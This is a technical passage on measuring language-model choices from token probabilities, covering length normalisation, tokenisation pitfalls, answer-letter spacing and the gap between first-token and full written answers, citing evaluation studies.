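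Dividing by the number of tokens, known as length normalisation, overcompensates in this case. Few endings are possible after " cooper", so the second token is easier to predict than the first and raises the average. "Defect" has no such token. Counting the end of the word as one more token still leaves "cooperate" ahead, at −0.63 against −0.86.

Length normalisation is nevertheless common because it often improves accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) suggest that this is because tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. The number of tokens in a string is then a rough guide to how rare the string is, and dividing by that number partly compensates for rarity. Length is a very crude guide, however, when the choice is between a one-token and a two-token word. The effect of length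 normalisation also depends heavily on the task. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% at picking the right continuation of a passage, but lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 25.4% at sorting questions into categories.

When options have several tokens, temperature can change which option the model writes most often, because the program applies it to each token separately. Suppose that " cooper" is the most likely first token and "ate" its most likely ending, but that "defect" is the more frequent answer at temperature 1. A program that always takes the most likely token will still write "cooperate". In this case, the first token predicts what the model writes at very low temperature, and the whole-word score predicts what it writes most often at temperature 1.

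### Spaces, capitals and shared openings

Whether two options share a first token depends on the tokeniser and on details of the prompt. The code documentation of MindFormers, a software library for language models, shows that GPT-2's tokeniser turns "Hello" into token 15496, " Hello" with a leading space into token 18435, and " hello" with a leading space and in lower case into token 23748. A researcher who reads the probability of only one of these tokens misses any probability the model gives to the other two.

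Pimentel and Meister list the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral among those whose tokenisers mark the beginnings of words. These tokenisers typically leave the mark off the first word of a text, so an option may begin with a different token, and split differently, when it opens a text than when it completes a sentence. Other tokenisers mark the ends of words. For these, multiplying the token probabilities gives the correct result for most words without adjustment, but words before punctuation or at the end of a text can need their own correction.

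Numbers are a common problem because some tokenisers give different numbers the same first token. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) looked for multiple-choice questions in which the text of one option is the beginning of another. They found 24 among 1,140 MMLU questions, 5 among 500 from CommonsenseQA, and none among 500 from OpenbookQA. Many of the MMLU cases were numbers, such as "2" and "200". A tokeniser that splits numbers into digits gives both options the same first token, so the gap is always zero. If the tokeniser stores "200" as a single token, the first tokens differ and the gap can take any value. Comparing first tokens can therefore work for a question in one model family and fail for the same question in another.

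The count leaves out pairs such as "very safe" and "very risky", where neither option contains the other but both start with the same word. For these pairs, the researcher can add "very" to the end of the prompt and compare the probabilities of " safe" and " risky" at the next position. This gives the same ratio as comparing the full options, because the probability of " very" is a factor in both and cancels. That probability is still worth recording because it shows how likely the model was to start either answer.

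A researcher can find such problems by tokenising the full prompt with each option attached, separately for every model, and looking for the first position where the two token lists differ. This check covers only the standard way of splitting a word. In Pimentel and Meister's example, a tokeniser might split "probability" into " prob" and "ability", but a model could also spell it out in smaller pieces, starting with " p" and "r". Softmax gives every such sequence a nonzero probability, so an exact total for the word would have to include them all.

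### Several wordings of one answer

Even a correct word probability covers only the wording that the researcher chose. Holtzman and colleagues call this problem surface form competition, in which strings with the same meaning have to share a limited amount of probability. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not an option. In another, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. Replacing "USA" with "U.S. of A." keeps the meaning the same, but the model then gives "Canada" the higher probability.

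Competition also matters in the invented example if the other endings of " cooper" lead to answers such as "cooperation", which express the same choice as "cooperate". The wordings that begin with " cooper" then have a total probability of 0.30, against at most 0.20 for those that begin with " defect". Comparing first tokens gives the better answer here, but only because these wordings happen to begin with the same token. The method misses "collaborate", which means much the same as "cooperate", and it groups "mat" with "matron" despite their different meanings.

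Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by comparing each option's probability with its probability after a neutral text:

score(A) = log P(A | prompt) − log P(A | neutral text)

The neutral text is usually a short fragment from the end of the prompt, such as "? the answer is:". The option's probability after this text is its prior, meaning its probability without the question. A rare wording has a low probability after both the neutral text and the full prompt, so the effect of its rarity largely cancels out.

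They show the size of the problem with the example of a bar that closed either because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gives "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the second wording is about 55 times less likely, though it explains the closure equally well. When the order is reversed, so that GPT-3 scores the bar closing after each reason, the log probability is about −12 for both times.

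The correction had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets in the study, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. On OpenbookQA, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on an easy set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this set favours stock answers that are likely regardless of the question.

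It is less clear that the gains come from removing competition. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects, so that the two options came first and the same sentence followed both. With only one sentence to score, wordings can't compete. They conclude that competition was the main reason the uncorrected scores did worse, but their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over eight models, uncorrected scores were 71.9% accurate on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while the prior correction reached 74.8% on the originals. Reversal improved uncorrected accuracy in four models, made no difference in one and reduced it in three, including the largest. The reversed questions also read less naturally, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

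### When other wordings cannot change the winner

Listing every synonym of an option is rarely possible, but Wiegreffe and colleagues show that it is often unnecessary. Let M be the mass on the options, here the total probability of their full strings. The rest, 1 − M, is the most that other wordings could add to any option. If it is smaller than the lead of the first option over the second, competition cannot change the winner:

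1 − M < P(first) − P(second)

In the example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45.

With two options, M is P(first) + P(second), and the condition simplifies to P(first) > ½. An option with more than half of all the probability wins, no matter how the model distributes the rest. Of the two models that preferred "Yes" to "No" by 4 to 1, one gave "Yes" a probability of 0.76, so competition cannot reverse its preference. The other gave "Yes" only 0.04, so synonyms of "No" could easily reverse that model's preference. In the invented example, neither "cooperate" nor "defect" has a probability close to one half, so competition could decide that choice too.

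The condition requires that no option's token sequence is the beginning of another's. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the options' probabilities then add up to at most 1. One of their proofs extends each option with every possible continuation until all the strings have the same length. An option's extensions have the same total probability as the option. No string can extend two options, and the probabilities of all strings of that length add up to 1. The argument fails for " mat" and " mat" + "ron" because the extensions of the first include those of the second, which would be counted twice.

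The prompt's format strongly affects how often the condition holds. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested davinci, the largest original GPT-3 model, on MMLU questions after showing it one worked example. The condition held for 3% of questions when the prompt contained only the question, 52% when it also listed the options, and 88% when it labelled them with letters and the model answered with a letter.

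More mass on the options did not always mean more accurate answers. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, two models without instruction training, were most accurate with the prompt that put the least mass on the options. Mass measures whether a model keeps to the listed options, not whether it chooses well among them. The prior correction always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it generally hurt the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, when the prompt listed them. These models are now several generations old, but a forced choice between preferences normally lists both options, and Wiegreffe and colleagues advise against the correction for instruction-trained models in that setting.

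### Marbles with a known ratio

All these corrections are hard to judge on questions of preference, because those questions have no correct probabilities to compare with. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) used questions with known probabilities. In one, someone draws a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with its colour. "Red" should have a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

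The correct logit gap is log(99/98), or about 0.01, but GPT-4o's probabilities correspond to a gap of about 6.2. Little of its probability went to other answers, and Lovering and colleagues had added up the probabilities of four spellings of each colour, with and without a capital and a leading space, so the problem was how the model divided the probability between the two words.

The study covered twelve models from 2024 or earlier, eight of them open-weight and four from OpenAI. Lovering and colleagues instructed the chat versions to match their probabilities to the numbers of marbles, and tested them on 165,000 marble problems with different colours, numbers and wordings. They measured the average distance between each model's probabilities and the correct ones, so a lower score is better. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour scored 0.15. The best model, GPT-3.5, scored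 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.40, and the worst model scored 0.55.

A model that has to name a single colour could reasonably name red every time, because red is the better guess. This could justify GPT-4o's answer about the red marble, but it does not explain the effects of particular words and their order. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o mini gave purple most of the probability in all 100 combinations of numbers, although white was more numerous in half of them. When white came first, the model tended to choose the more numerous colour.

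Averaging over both orders may not correct this, because the benefit of coming first depends on the word. Purple has the higher probability in one order regardless of the numbers, so the average may still lean towards purple. Reversing the order also can't remove a bias towards the word itself, because "purple" always refers to the same option, whereas a researcher can attach the letter "A" to either of two portfolios. The marble study could detect the bias because it gave each colour the larger number equally often, but a preference study usually can't vary what an option is worth in this way.

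Lovering and colleagues also examined word frequency, and found a statistically significant effect for numbers but not for colour names. They estimated frequency from a public collection of three trillion tokens because the developers had not published their training data. In the base models, which had no instruction training, a larger difference in frequency between the two numbers went with less accurate probabilities, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.71 on the marble problems. In OpenAI's four chat models the relation was reversed, with correlations from −0.40 to −0.61. These correlations do not establish that frequency caused the errors, but they suggest that the particular numbers in a prompt may affect a logit gap for reasons unrelated to their size, which would matter for portfolio choices too.

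Instruction training made the models' answers more concentrated, reducing the entropy of their colour choices by 0.50 bits on average. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Training may therefore be one reason why gap sizes are not comparable between models.

### Repairs and the bias each leaves

The simplest fix is to use only options that are single tokens in every model under comparison. Neither option can then be just a piece of the other, and the end-of-word factors are usually close to 1. But this limits researchers to fairly common words, and it does not remove the biases towards particular words and positions seen in the marble study. A single-token word can also be the start of longer words, as " mat" is.

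Adding up the probabilities of an option's spellings includes answers that differ only in capitalization or a leading space. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their four spellings leave out many other grammatical ways to continue the sentence. If "Defect" without a space splits into two tokens, adding the probability of the first token alone would also count other words that start with it.

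Whole-string scoring, with the end-of-word factor, gives the correct probability of each wording under the model, but that probability may depend on how the tokeniser splits the words. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models give a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when the tokeniser splits it, and that the effect grows during training. The estimate comes from strings near the cutoff for entering the vocabulary, mostly in small models trained on English. If the effect holds more widely, "defect" has an advantage over "cooperate" that the chain rule can't remove, because it only multiplies the model's probabilities. Dividing by length would counteract this advantage by an arbitrary amount.

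How well the prior correction works depends on the neutral text. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the original GPT-3 study used "Answer:" or "A:" and found an improvement on only 5 of 17 datasets. Holtzman and colleagues had much better results with texts suited to each task.

The correction can remove the preference that a researcher wants to measure. Suppose a model asked about its priorities gives "peace" a probability of 0.40 and "profit" 0.20, and after a neutral text gives them 0.20 and 0.05. The question has doubled the probability of "peace" and quadrupled that of "profit", so "profit" gets the higher corrected score. This is reasonable if "peace" was ahead only because it is a more common word. But if the model leans towards peace whatever the question, the correction has removed that preference. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the same effect in tests of knowledge, where an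 answer that suits many questions gets too low a score. Labelling the options with letters avoids rare wordings and split words without this correction, but models can also be biased towards particular letters.

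## Option letters and the space before them

Researchers can avoid most problems with split words by listing the options under letters and asking the model to reply with a letter. They then compare the probabilities of "A" and "B", even if the options are whole paragraphs. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit of language models, reports that each letter from A to J is one token in all its main tokenisers. Researchers can also swap which option goes with which letter to correct for a bias towards one label.

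In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured models' opinions on survey questions using the probability of each answer letter as the next token. They converted the letters' log probabilities to probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned at most 100 log probabilities per position, and that of another developer, AI21, returned 10. If a letter was missing from the list, they gave it either the lowest listed probability or the total probability of all unlisted tokens, whichever was smaller. This is the highest probability the letter could have had, so the method may overstate the probability of an unpopular answer.

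### Two tokens for one letter

A letter with a space before it is usually a different token from the same letter without one. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with "Answer:", so the researcher has to decide where the next space belongs:

- **Space in the prompt.** The prompt ends with "Answer: " and the researcher reads the probabilities of "A" and "B".
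- **Space with the letter.** The prompt ends with "Answer:" and the researcher reads the probabilities of " A" and " B".

Both versions produce the text "Answer: A", but they differ in the last token of the prompt and in the token that the researcher reads.

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of where to put the space, found that published work differs. Santurkar and colleagues put the space in the prompt, as did Wang, Ma and colleagues in *My Answer is C*. The paper that introduced MMLU, a widely used test with questions from 57 subjects, kept the space with the letter. Lighteval, an evaluation program from the company Hugging Face, varies the placement by dataset.

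There is a reasonable argument for each version. The letters in the list of options usually start a line, with no space before them. If the prompt includes the space before the answer, the answer is the same token as the label in the list, which might help the model match the two. *Mind the Gap* measured how similar Llama 3.1's internal representations of these tokens are, on a scale where identical ones score 1. A label in the list scored about 0.6 against the same letter with a space and 0.2 against a different letter with a space. Without spaces, the scores were 1 and about 0.3, so the right letter stood out more clearly.

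The argument for keeping the space with the letter is that tokenisers normally do so. Given the complete text "Answer: A", Llama's tokeniser makes " A" the last token. A separate space followed by "A" is an unusual way to split this text, and the model has probably had little training on it.

### How much the space matters

*Mind the Gap* compared the two versions on 15 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, using MMLU and five other multiple-choice datasets. On MMLU, every model was more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.11 percentage points for Mistral 7B to 2.46 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. The abstract's figure of "up to 11%" comes from Qwen 2.5 72B, which gained 11.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text. A gain that large is unusual, but it occurred in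 the largest model in the study, so using a large model does not rule out a large effect.

Llama 3.1 8B also answered the MMLU questions in several other formats:

| Prompt format | Accuracy, space in the prompt | Accuracy, space with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Five worked examples first | 63.90% | 65.78% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 69.64% | 70.11% |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.07% | 64.18% |
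| Options before the question | 44.52% | 48.02% |
| Space before each letter in the list | 61.89% | 63.25% |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.21% | 62.21% |

The difference was not significant when the model reasoned first. With numbers it was zero, because this tokeniser always splits a space from the digit after it, so both versions produce the same tokens. Using numbers therefore avoids the problem in Llama 3.1, but accuracy is slightly lower than with the better letter version.

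Moving the space changed this model's accuracy more than shuffling the options did. Accuracy varied by about one point across the original order and five random ones, while moving the space changed it by at least 1.4 points in every order. Order may still matter as much as the space for a single question, because individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays about the same. For example, a model that always answered "A" would score about 25% in any random order, but the option it chose would change whenever a different one came first.

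The space also affected calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its chosen letter a probability of 70%. *Mind the Gap* measured this by sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Keeping the space with the letter reduced the average difference in 12 of the 15 models. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points. It rose slightly for Qwen 2.5 7B, rose by about one point for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and stayed at about 20 points for the instruction-trained version of the same Gemma model.

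Calibration matters for first-token comparison because it depends on the size of the probabilities as well as on which letter is most probable. If the space before the letter changes calibration, it has changed how strongly the model appears to favour its answers.

### A new leader in almost the same order

The placement of the space also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.31% to 81.93% when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.24% to 82.60% when the space was in the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* presents this as a warning about leaderboards, but does not calculate how similar the two full rankings are.

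They are nearly identical. Apart from the two leaders, only the two versions of Gemma 3 4B changed places, in 12th and 13th position. Four models therefore moved by one rank each. Spearman's rank correlation uses the squared differences in rank, d², and the number of models, n:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (15 × 224) ≈ 0.993

The high correlation is partly due to the wide range of the models' scores, from about 24% to 82%. Every model scored higher after the change, and their gains differed by at most 2.35 points, so two models could swap ranks only if their original scores were closer than that. Only 10 of the 105 pairs were that close, and two of those pairs swapped ranks.

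The large number of questions also helps keep the ranking stable. MMLU has 14,042, and moving the space can correct some answers and spoil others, so the changes can partly cancel out. If it corrected 5.5% of a model's answers and spoiled 4.5%, accuracy would rise by only one point, although one answer in ten had changed. *Mind the Gap* reports the net change in accuracy but not how many answers changed, so the real proportion of changed answers could be higher or lower than in this example.

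With a single prompt, there are no other questions to offset an error. If the logit gap between two options is +0.3 with one version and −0.2 with the other, the model's apparent preference reverses. Averaging over many questions shrinks the part of the effect that varies independently between questions. With 14,042 questions, the standard deviation of that part falls by a factor of about 118, the square root of 14,042. Any shift that all the questions share remains, as Qwen's result on HellaSwag shows. So a correlation of 0.993 between two rankings on MMLU is no reason to expect that a ranking based on one preference question would survive the same change.

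### Picking a token or adding both

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, resolves the conflict by putting a space before every letter in the list of options. The prompt still ends with "Answer:", without a space after it. The label and the answer are then both " A", and the tokeniser splits the text in its usual way. This makes the format consistent but does not necessarily improve accuracy. In the table above, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.25% with the extra spaces and 63.93% without them. The answer's token included the space in both cases.

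Another solution is to add up the probabilities of both tokens at the same position:

P(option A) = P("A") + P(" A")

Lovering and colleagues did this for the spellings of their colour words. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) did the same for yes-or-no answers, adding the probabilities of all the valid tokens for each answer and then rescaling the two totals. In this invented example, the prompt ends with "Answer:":

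| Tokens read | Probability of A | Probability of B | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a space | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Without a space | 0.01 | 0.04 | B |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.44 | A |

A researcher who read only the tokens without a space would find odds of 4 to 1 for B, based on 5% of the probability. Adding each letter's probabilities with and without the space prevents this mistake. Adding the logits instead would amount to multiplying the probabilities.

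The two versions that *Mind the Gap* compared also use different prompts, so the sum does not average them. The sum can also include replies that don't name an option. " A" is an English word, so "A cautious investor would wait" begins with the same token as a choice of option A. "B" is not an everyday word, so A gets a small advantage unrelated to the options. Swapping the options can remove this advantage.

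The right token also depends on what comes before the answer. After "I choose Option", the natural next token is a letter with a space before it. When a chat model begins its reply with the letter, there is usually no space, so it is worth reporting the probability of each version for every model.

### Letters against whole strings

When options are labeled with letters, the model also has to connect each letter with the text beside it. For questions with known right answers, researchers can check whether using letters gives a better or worse measurement than whole-string scoring, which uses the probabilities of all the option's tokens.

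Gu and colleagues used both methods to test 15 models on ten multiple-choice datasets. These were base models from 2024 or earlier, without instruction training, and each prompt began with five worked examples. The table shows results for five of the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, whole strings | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, whole strings |
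|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 26.6% | 44.6% | 24.3% | 66.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 27.2% | 49.7% | 27.7% | 79.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 54.2% | 41.4% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3% | 57.1% | 63.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 89.1% | 89.5% |

The weaker models score close to chance with letters, although their whole-string scores show that they have some of the relevant knowledge. Falcon and Llama 2 score within five points of each other on both datasets with whole strings, but Falcon scores 25 points below Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge with letters. Most of that difference reflects skill with the format. Gu and colleagues also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Its MMLU score with letters stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, and then overtook its whole-string score.

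Strong models do better on most datasets when scored on option letters than on whole answer strings, but the two methods also use different prompts. The lettered prompt shows the model all the options, while the whole-string prompt contains only the question, and the program scores each option separately. This makes it harder for the model to compare options, and an option such as "none of the above" makes little sense without the others. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whole strings still gave better results, even for the strongest model. The options in these tests complete a piece of text, which is what a base model's training prepares it to do.

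Gu and colleagues recommend scoring each model both ways on every dataset and keeping the better result. Preference questions have no correct answers, so researchers can't compare accuracy on them, but they can test each model on easy questions with known answers in the same lettered format. If a model scores near chance on these, its choices between "A" and "B" on other questions are probably weak evidence of which option it prefers.

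### Which sentence is better?

The case for scoring the text directly comes from linguistics. A researcher can check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", as it should, or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word should come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared direct measurements with three kinds of question in three Flan-T5 models (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI.

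The experiment closest to first-token comparison tested whether models picked the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method compared the probabilities of the two full sentences. The question method numbered the sentences, asked which was better, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2", averaged over both orders. Across all the experiments, the direct method was nearly always the most accurate. Questions produced more accurate answers when the prompt contained both sentences than when it contained only one and asked for "Yes" or "No".

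Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the underlying knowledge. They don't reject questions altogether, and they note that they tested few models and used no worked examples. Both of their methods use probabilities, so the experiment does not compare probabilities with written answers.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) repeated the comparison with 17 newer instruction-trained models, and some of the larger ones reversed the result. He wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, in answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". He marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, for a total of 2,256 comparisons.

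His forced choice is also a first-token comparison. The models did not write an answer, and Pasternak read the probabilities of "A" and "B" in both orders. With C_A for the prompt in which the better sentence is A, and C_B for the one in which it is B, a model was right if

log P("A" | C_A) + log P("B" | C_B) > log P("B" | C_A) + log P("A" | C_B)

This is the same as adding the two logit gaps in favour of the better sentence and checking that the total is positive. It is therefore the mirrored correction Buchanan and Foster applied to portfolios, without the division by two.

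For the smaller models, whole-string scoring was significantly more accurate, as in Hu and Levy's study. Forced choice became more accurate as models grew, and Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with one prompt and 91.7% with another, both well above its whole-string score. The 12- and 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 models also did much better by forced choice, as did Qwen 3.5 27B by a smaller margin, but for each of these three models only one of the two prompts gave a significant advantage. The benefit of forced choice depends on the prompt's wording as well as on the model.

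Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce bold text or capitals for emphasis unless asked, so these marks make both sentences improbable and obscure the difference between them. In a forced choice, the marks are already in the prompt, and the model can compare the sentences side by side. He tested this by replacing the usual marks with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Whole-string accuracy fell more than forced-choice accuracy, and forced choice was significantly better in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. The result supports his explanation, though only for one kind of linguistic judgement.

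In a smaller check, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini which of two sentences sounded more natural and compared its letter probabilities with the letter it returned. With familiar words, the model favoured the expected sentence 99% of the time by either measure. With invented nouns, it did so 60% of the time by the returned letter and 59% by the letter probabilities. Such close agreement is unsurprising when the whole answer is one letter, and is weak evidence about longer replies. Bonial and colleagues scored each of their other models in only one way, so Qwen3 32B's 85% (by whole strings) and GPT-5.4's 75% (by letters) don't show which model is better.

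Pasternak also argues that the two methods may measure different abilities, because a model could use different knowledge to produce a sentence than to interpret one. In his test, both methods have the same correct answer, so the more accurate one better tests whether the model can tell the sentences apart. With preferences, the methods can give different answers without either being wrong. For example, a model might usually write cautious financial advice but pick bolder advice when it sees both side by side. Whole-string scoring is closer to measuring what the model tends to write, while a lettered choice is closer to measuring what it picks from a list.

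## Survey questions answered by first token and in full text

A person who asks a chat model for an opinion gets a written answer, which may begin with a letter, a courtesy or a refusal. Which option it finally chooses depends on all the ways the answer could begin. Let x be the prompt and t any possible first token. The probability that the written answer chooses option A is

P(answer A | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(answer A | x, t)

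The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. First-token comparison uses only the probabilities of "A" and "B", and takes for granted that an answer beginning with "A" goes on to choose A. In this invented example, a model has four ways to begin:

| First token | Probability | Answer then chooses A | Answer then chooses B | Answer chooses neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.06 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
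| "B" | 0.03 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| "I" | 0.31 | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| All answers | 1.00 | 23% | 48% | 29% |

The letter A is twice as probable as B as the first token, but the model chooses B about twice as often as A in its written answers, because most of them begin with "Sure" and in those it usually chooses B.

### Six chat models and 414 opinion questions

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how often a model's first-token answer differs from its full-text answer. They tested six chat models, all long since replaced by newer ones: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The 414 questions came from Pew Research Center opinion polls on public issues. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. "Refused" was one of the options, and its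 letter counted as a possible first-token answer.

The instructions had four wordings. The loosest told the model to select one of the listed options. A firmer one added that it should give only a single letter, and the firmest added that it should start its answer with a single letter. The fourth added a dummy question with options named "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C".

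For the first-token reading, Wang, Ma and colleagues took the most probable option letter. For the written answer, they let the model continue, always taking the most likely token, and used their trained classifier to identify the option given in the text. In the Llama 2 family, the two readings disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the 7B model and 13.3% for the 70B model. Two independent, uniformly random choices among five options would disagree 80% of the time, so the smallest model's first-token letter predicted its written answer only a little better than a random guess.

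The Mistral models' first-token and full-text answers generally disagreed less. Moving from the loosest to the firmest of the three plain instructions reduced the disagreement in every model except the newer Mistral 7B, but never removed it.

### Refusals, openings and copied letters

Refusals account for much of the disagreement. The 7B Llama 2 refused to answer more than half of the questions, and the 70B model refused fewer than a tenth. Some refusals were selections of the "Refused" option, and others were written statements that the model had no personal opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues had reported low refusal rates for their models, but they had left "Refused" out of the possible answers. Their method therefore counts every refusal as an opinion, because one of the remaining letters always has the highest probability.

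Firmer instructions generally produced fewer refusals, so strict prompts bring the first-token and full-text answers closer together partly by changing what the model writes. This complicates their use as a remedy for researchers who want to know what users will see. Users rarely demand a single letter, so the first token may agree well with the full text under a strict prompt, but that text is not what users would get.

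Wang, Ma and colleagues found that a considerable share of the disagreement remained even without refusals. Conversational openings are one reason. One model was asked how American universities compare with those of other developed nations and told to give only a letter. It began with "Sure!", mentioned the information in the question, and only then chose "C. Above average". The study has no separate count of such openings, so their share of the disagreement is unknown.

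Models sometimes give the answer letter after the first token. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Look at the Text*, a follow-up study on MMLU, that Llama 2 always began its replies with a space token and that Gemma 7B usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter. They therefore also read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the readings slightly more stable when the prompt changed, but they were still less stable than the written answers, so reading the wrong position explains only part of the problem.

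The dummy question caused a different error. When the prompt included it, the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the firmest plain instruction. Since the options appeared in random order, a model that chose by content would pick C in about a fifth of questions with five options. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the letters, so the dummy question distorted the first token much more than the final choice. When Wang, Ma and colleagues changed the dummy question's answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token readings and the written answers moved from C towards A and B.

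A high probability for the listed letters does not show that the first token reflects a model's opinion, because a model that merely copies "C" from an example may also put nearly all its probability on valid options. The researchers advise against such examples for opinion questions, which have no correct answer to put in the example. In five of the six models, the example led to more disagreement between the first token and the full text than the firmest instruction without an example did.

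### The same comparison with correct answers

MMLU questions have correct answers, so they can show which reading does better as a test of knowledge. Wang, Ma and colleagues used the instruction to give only a single letter:

| Model | Readings disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
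| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The written answers were more accurate for every model, and the advantage was largest for the two models whose written answers differed most often from their first-token answers. Mixtral's two accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, although its first-token and written answers differ on one question in eleven. Accuracy doesn't capture all of these differences, because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right, and replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged.

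Refusals can reverse the advantage of written answers over first-token answers. The 7B Llama 2 refused all 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its written accuracy there was zero, but some of its first-token answers were correct. In this section, the first-token answers are more useful for studying the model's knowledge, while the refusals matter for studying the responses users receive.

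In a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues examined how small changes to the question affect each reading. They tested Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and the two smaller Llama 2 models, adding typos, swapping letters or words, reordering the options, and adding the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". They measured stability by the entropy of repeated answers, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 2 bits if the answers are spread evenly over four options.

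Reordering the options had the largest effect. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy of the answers was 1.04 bits by first token and 0.68 bits by written answer. For Gemma, it was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by written answer. For Mistral, whose first token and written answer disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, it was 0.52 by either measure. With the three extra options in the list, the first-token answer changed on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama and Gemma models. For Mistral, about a quarter of the answers changed by either measure.

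Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried to correct the first-token answers with PriDe, a method that estimates a model's bias towards each letter and removes it from the probabilities. For the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed on more than half of the questions, the written answers were still less biased towards particular letters than the corrected first-token answers.

However, some of the stability of written answers comes from refusals. On the moral scenarios, Llama 2 7B's written answers had no measurable letter bias because the model never chose a letter. A model that refuses regardless of the wording is perfectly consistent, but we can't tell from its refusals how stable its choices would be. The evidence linking disagreement to instability also comes from only four models.

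### Forcing a different opening

Models in 2026 follow formatting instructions much better than Llama 2 did, but their first tokens can still be a poor guide to their conclusions. Kim and No (2026) tested this for mathematics in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. They ranked the possible first tokens of a model's solution by probability, forced the model to start with a chosen one, and let it write the rest as usual. They skipped spaces and the markers that open a reasoning section, so the tokens were mostly words such as "First", "Let" and "To". The problems below come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

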